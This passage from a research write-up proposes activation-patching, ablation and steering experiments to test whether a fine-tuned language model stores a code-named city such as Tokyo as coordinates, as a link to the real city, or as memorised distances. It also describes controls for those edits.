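*Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to copy activations from prompts that placed a British town "near" a city into prompts that gave a distance in miles. In Gemma 2 2B, this had a strong effect in the first layers, at the end of the stated number. The result is preliminary, and it is less direct evidence because it concerns how the model processes distance phrases rather than where it places the towns.

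*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that patching could shift a model's answers on spatial tasks, but that the features behind those answers overlapped little between tasks. The model might therefore not use coordinate directions fitted on prompts such as "The location of Tokyo" when it answers distance questions. Fitting the directions on distance questions would be safer.

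### Removing the coordinates or the city

Once a probe has found the three coordinate directions, let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. For an activation h at the code name and the average activation μ of all named cities, the edit is

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − μ)

This gives the code name the average city's coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same formula to remove a single direction that tracks which language a model is writing in.

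It matters where the researcher applies the edit, because later layers may restore the coordinates it removes. Let δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the code name's activation at layer 15. The researcher can remove the coordinate directions from δ alone, by replacing δ with δ − UUᵀδ, and let the later layers run normally. Under coordinate placement, this removes the position that fine-tuning added, so the model should no longer be able to give the distances, country or name. Under entity retrieval, the rest of δ still identifies the code name as Tokyo, and later layers can recall Tokyo's coordinates as they would for the real name.

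Removing the coordinates at every later layer is a harsher test. If a linked model computes distances from coordinates, it should then stop giving correct distances but still identify the city as Tokyo. The prediction about the country is less certain, because *More than Correlation* found that making a model's internal positions less accurate also made it worse at predicting words such as a city's country. If the edit also stops Gemma from naming Japan as the real Tokyo's country, the same failure for the code name is not evidence of coordinate placement.

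The opposite edit removes the city and keeps the coordinates. The researcher averages the activations for "Tokyo" over many prompts, subtracts the average for all cities and removes the coordinate part. The remaining direction distinguishes Tokyo in other ways, such as its size and its connection with Japan. If the model has linked the code name to Tokyo, removing this direction from the code name's activations should make it fail questions about the city's name, food and distances, as long as the edit comes before the model recalls the coordinates. A model that has learned only a position for the code name should still give accurate distances.

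Removing Tokyo's direction at layer 15 may change almost nothing if the trained vector hardly resembles Tokyo's activation there. The researcher should first find the layer at which the code name's activation becomes more like Tokyo's than like other cities'. If there is no such layer, the claim that the model links the code name to Tokyo is harder to defend.

It is also possible that the coordinate directions actually represent countries. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in arithmetic. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, they looked for geometric shapes, such as helices, in the activations of three models doing sums. They then removed related quantities to test whether each shape came from the quantity they had probed. In 81% of 1,330 cases, it came from a related quantity instead. Editing the shapes that came from related quantities changed the answers about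 as often as editing the others, so changing the output by editing a direction doesn't prove that the direction is labelled correctly. For geography, a researcher can first remove the country information, as Barenholtz did, then repeat the edit with whatever location information is left.

### Shifting the hidden place

Moving a position is more informative than removing it, because geometry predicts how much every distance should change. The researcher fits a linear map C from known cities' positions, written as unit vectors, to their activations. To move the code name from x to x′, they add

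C(x′ − x)

to its activation. The probe's own weights are less suitable for this, since they may rely on directions in which real cities hardly differ.

For example, moving Tokyo's code name 10 degrees south would put it at 25.7°N, 139.7°E, in the open Pacific about 1,110 km from Tokyo. In this case, x′ − x is about (−0.068, 0.058, −0.150).

| Anchor city | Distance from Tokyo | Distance after the shift | Change |
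|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 7,830 km | 6,730 km | −1,100 km |
| Singapore | 5,320 km | 4,700 km | −620 km |
| Mumbai | 6,720 km | 6,840 km | +120 km |
| Los Angeles | 8,810 km | 9,450 km | +640 km |
| Moscow | 7,480 km | 8,380 km | +900 km |

Heinzerling and Inui found that editing one property often changed answers about unrelated ones, and suggested that some directions represent small and large numbers in general. An edit along such a direction would make all five distances longer or all five shorter, so it could not produce the mixture of increases and decreases seen here, with Sydney closer and Moscow farther away.

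The implied location should also move in proportion to the edit. A shift of 5 degrees should move it about half as far, and a shift north should reverse the signs. If the location instead stays at Tokyo and then jumps to Okinawa or Manila, the model may be choosing among known cities. Jumps may also occur because some numbers are common in the training data. When Heinzerling and Inui edited the population of Zittau, a German town, the answers rose from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, with long stretches in which they did not change. They suggest that the last two figures are common in the training data because they were the populations of China and the world. A model may favor rounded distances in the same way, so the researcher should check many anchors before deciding that the location has jumped.

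A successful shift shows that the model computes distances from a position, which rules out pure distance lookup. It doesn't show where the position came from, since a model that linked the code name to Tokyo could use Tokyo's coordinates in the same calculation. Asking for the city's name after the shift helps determine this. A model that made this link may still answer "Tokyo" while computing distances from a point in the Pacific, whereas if a model gets the name from the position, its answer should change or become less certain.

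The layer at which the shift starts to work is also evidence. If it works immediately after layer 15 for the code name, but only several layers later for the real word "Tokyo", fine-tuning probably added the position directly.

### Blending two cities

A researcher could train steering vectors v₁ for Paris and v₂ for New York at the same layer, then blend them as (1 − t)v₁ + tv₂. If the vectors encode positions linearly, the implied location should move along the great circle from Paris to New York as t rises from 0 to 1. It should be about 1,380 km from Paris at t = 0.25 and about 2,920 km away, in the mid-Atlantic, at t = 0.5. If the vectors are instead links to cities, the implied location should stay near Paris, then jump to New York.

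Distance lookup gives yet another result, because blending two lists could average the distances for each anchor. Asking about Reykjavik would reveal this averaging, as in the two-city design.

A jump in the answers does not rule out a map. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one day to another, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any day. When they moved it along the loop, the answers went through the days in order. Straight lines also caused jumps when the model had learned a five-by-five grid of tokens from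 its prompt, which is closer to a map than the loop of days is.

Jumps may be normal for language models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that activations from real text lie in separate regions, called basins, and that a model's layers pull nearby activations into them. Steering moves an activation from one basin to another. English had a much larger basin than Chinese or Greek. If famous cities also have larger basins than obscure ones, this might help explain why a model would turn Ankara into Istanbul, but nobody has tested this for cities.

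A slide would therefore be good evidence that fine-tuning stored a position, but a jump would leave the question open. To interpret a jump, the researcher should first blend the activations of the real names "Paris" and "New York". If that blend also produces a jump, the jump at the code name is not evidence of how fine-tuning stored the city.

Following a curved surface fitted to the activations of known cities might avoid the jumps, but this is difficult over the Atlantic, where there are few cities to fit it to. A route from Paris to Moscow has plenty of cities, but what looks like smooth movement there might only be a series of links to Frankfurt, Warsaw and Minsk. Running both routes would help, as would blending vectors trained on unnamed ocean points.

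The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a code name that stands for Tokyo, or for Paris and New York in the blend.

| Edit at the code name | Entity retrieval | Coordinate placement | Distance lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove coordinate directions from δ alone | Little change, because later layers recall Tokyo's coordinates | Distances, country and name fail | Distances survive |
| Remove the directions that identify Tokyo | Name and food fail; distances fail too if the edit is early enough | Distances survive; the name may fail | Distances survive |
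| Shift the coordinates south | Distances shift if the edit comes after the recall; the name stays Tokyo | Distances shift as geometry requires; the name changes or becomes uncertain | Distances do not follow the shift |
| Blend the vectors for Paris and New York | Implied location jumps | Implied location slides, unless the blend leaves the normal range | Distances average and may fit no single place |

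### Controls for the edits

Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so each edit needs a random one for comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* scales its random directions to the same length as the real edit, which works well as a control for the coordinate shift. Kumar and colleagues compare their edits with random subspaces of the same number of dimensions. Matching only the number of dimensions is too weak a control for removal, because three random directions out of 3,840 contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, and removing them would almost never matter. A fairer comparison removes directions that hold about as much of the activation as the coordinate directions do, such as those for another property of cities.

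The researcher should also make every edit at the real names of Tokyo and other cities, to check for damage unrelated to the code name. Edits should skip the anchor city's tokens, because changing where the model places the anchor could also change the distance it gives.

A model may also recover from an edit, because later layers can restore what the researcher removed or because the location may already have passed from the code name to the end of the question. To counter this, Heinzerling and Inui edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name. Doing the same here reduces the risk of a false negative but makes it harder to distinguish a location that fine-tuning wrote from one that the model recalled later, so both single-layer and wider edits are needed.

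Edited activations can fall outside the range the model normally produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering in a straight line could push a model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve of real activations kept them closer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested seven language models and found that concepts depend mainly on an activation's direction, but that changing its length can make steering unstable. A researcher can keep the edited activation at its original length and limit the shift to positions where real cities have similar activations.

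Finlayson and colleagues offer a further check, based on how an activation's length changes as it passes through the layers. Activations from ordinary text usually grow moderately, whereas artificial ones with similar statistics often shrink at first. If the shifted code name's activation shrinks while the real "Tokyo" activation grows, the model is probably not treating the code name as a normal place, and bad distances would be weak evidence about whether the model uses coordinates.

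An edit that has no effect may be in the wrong place. To check, the researcher can replace the code name's entire activation with that of "Sydney" at the same layer. If the model then gives Sydney's distances, it uses the activation at that token and layer. If a coordinate shift there still fails, either the researcher has the wrong directions or the model doesn't use a linear position. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, the location must reach the answer by another route, and the smaller edits won't be informative until the researcher finds it.
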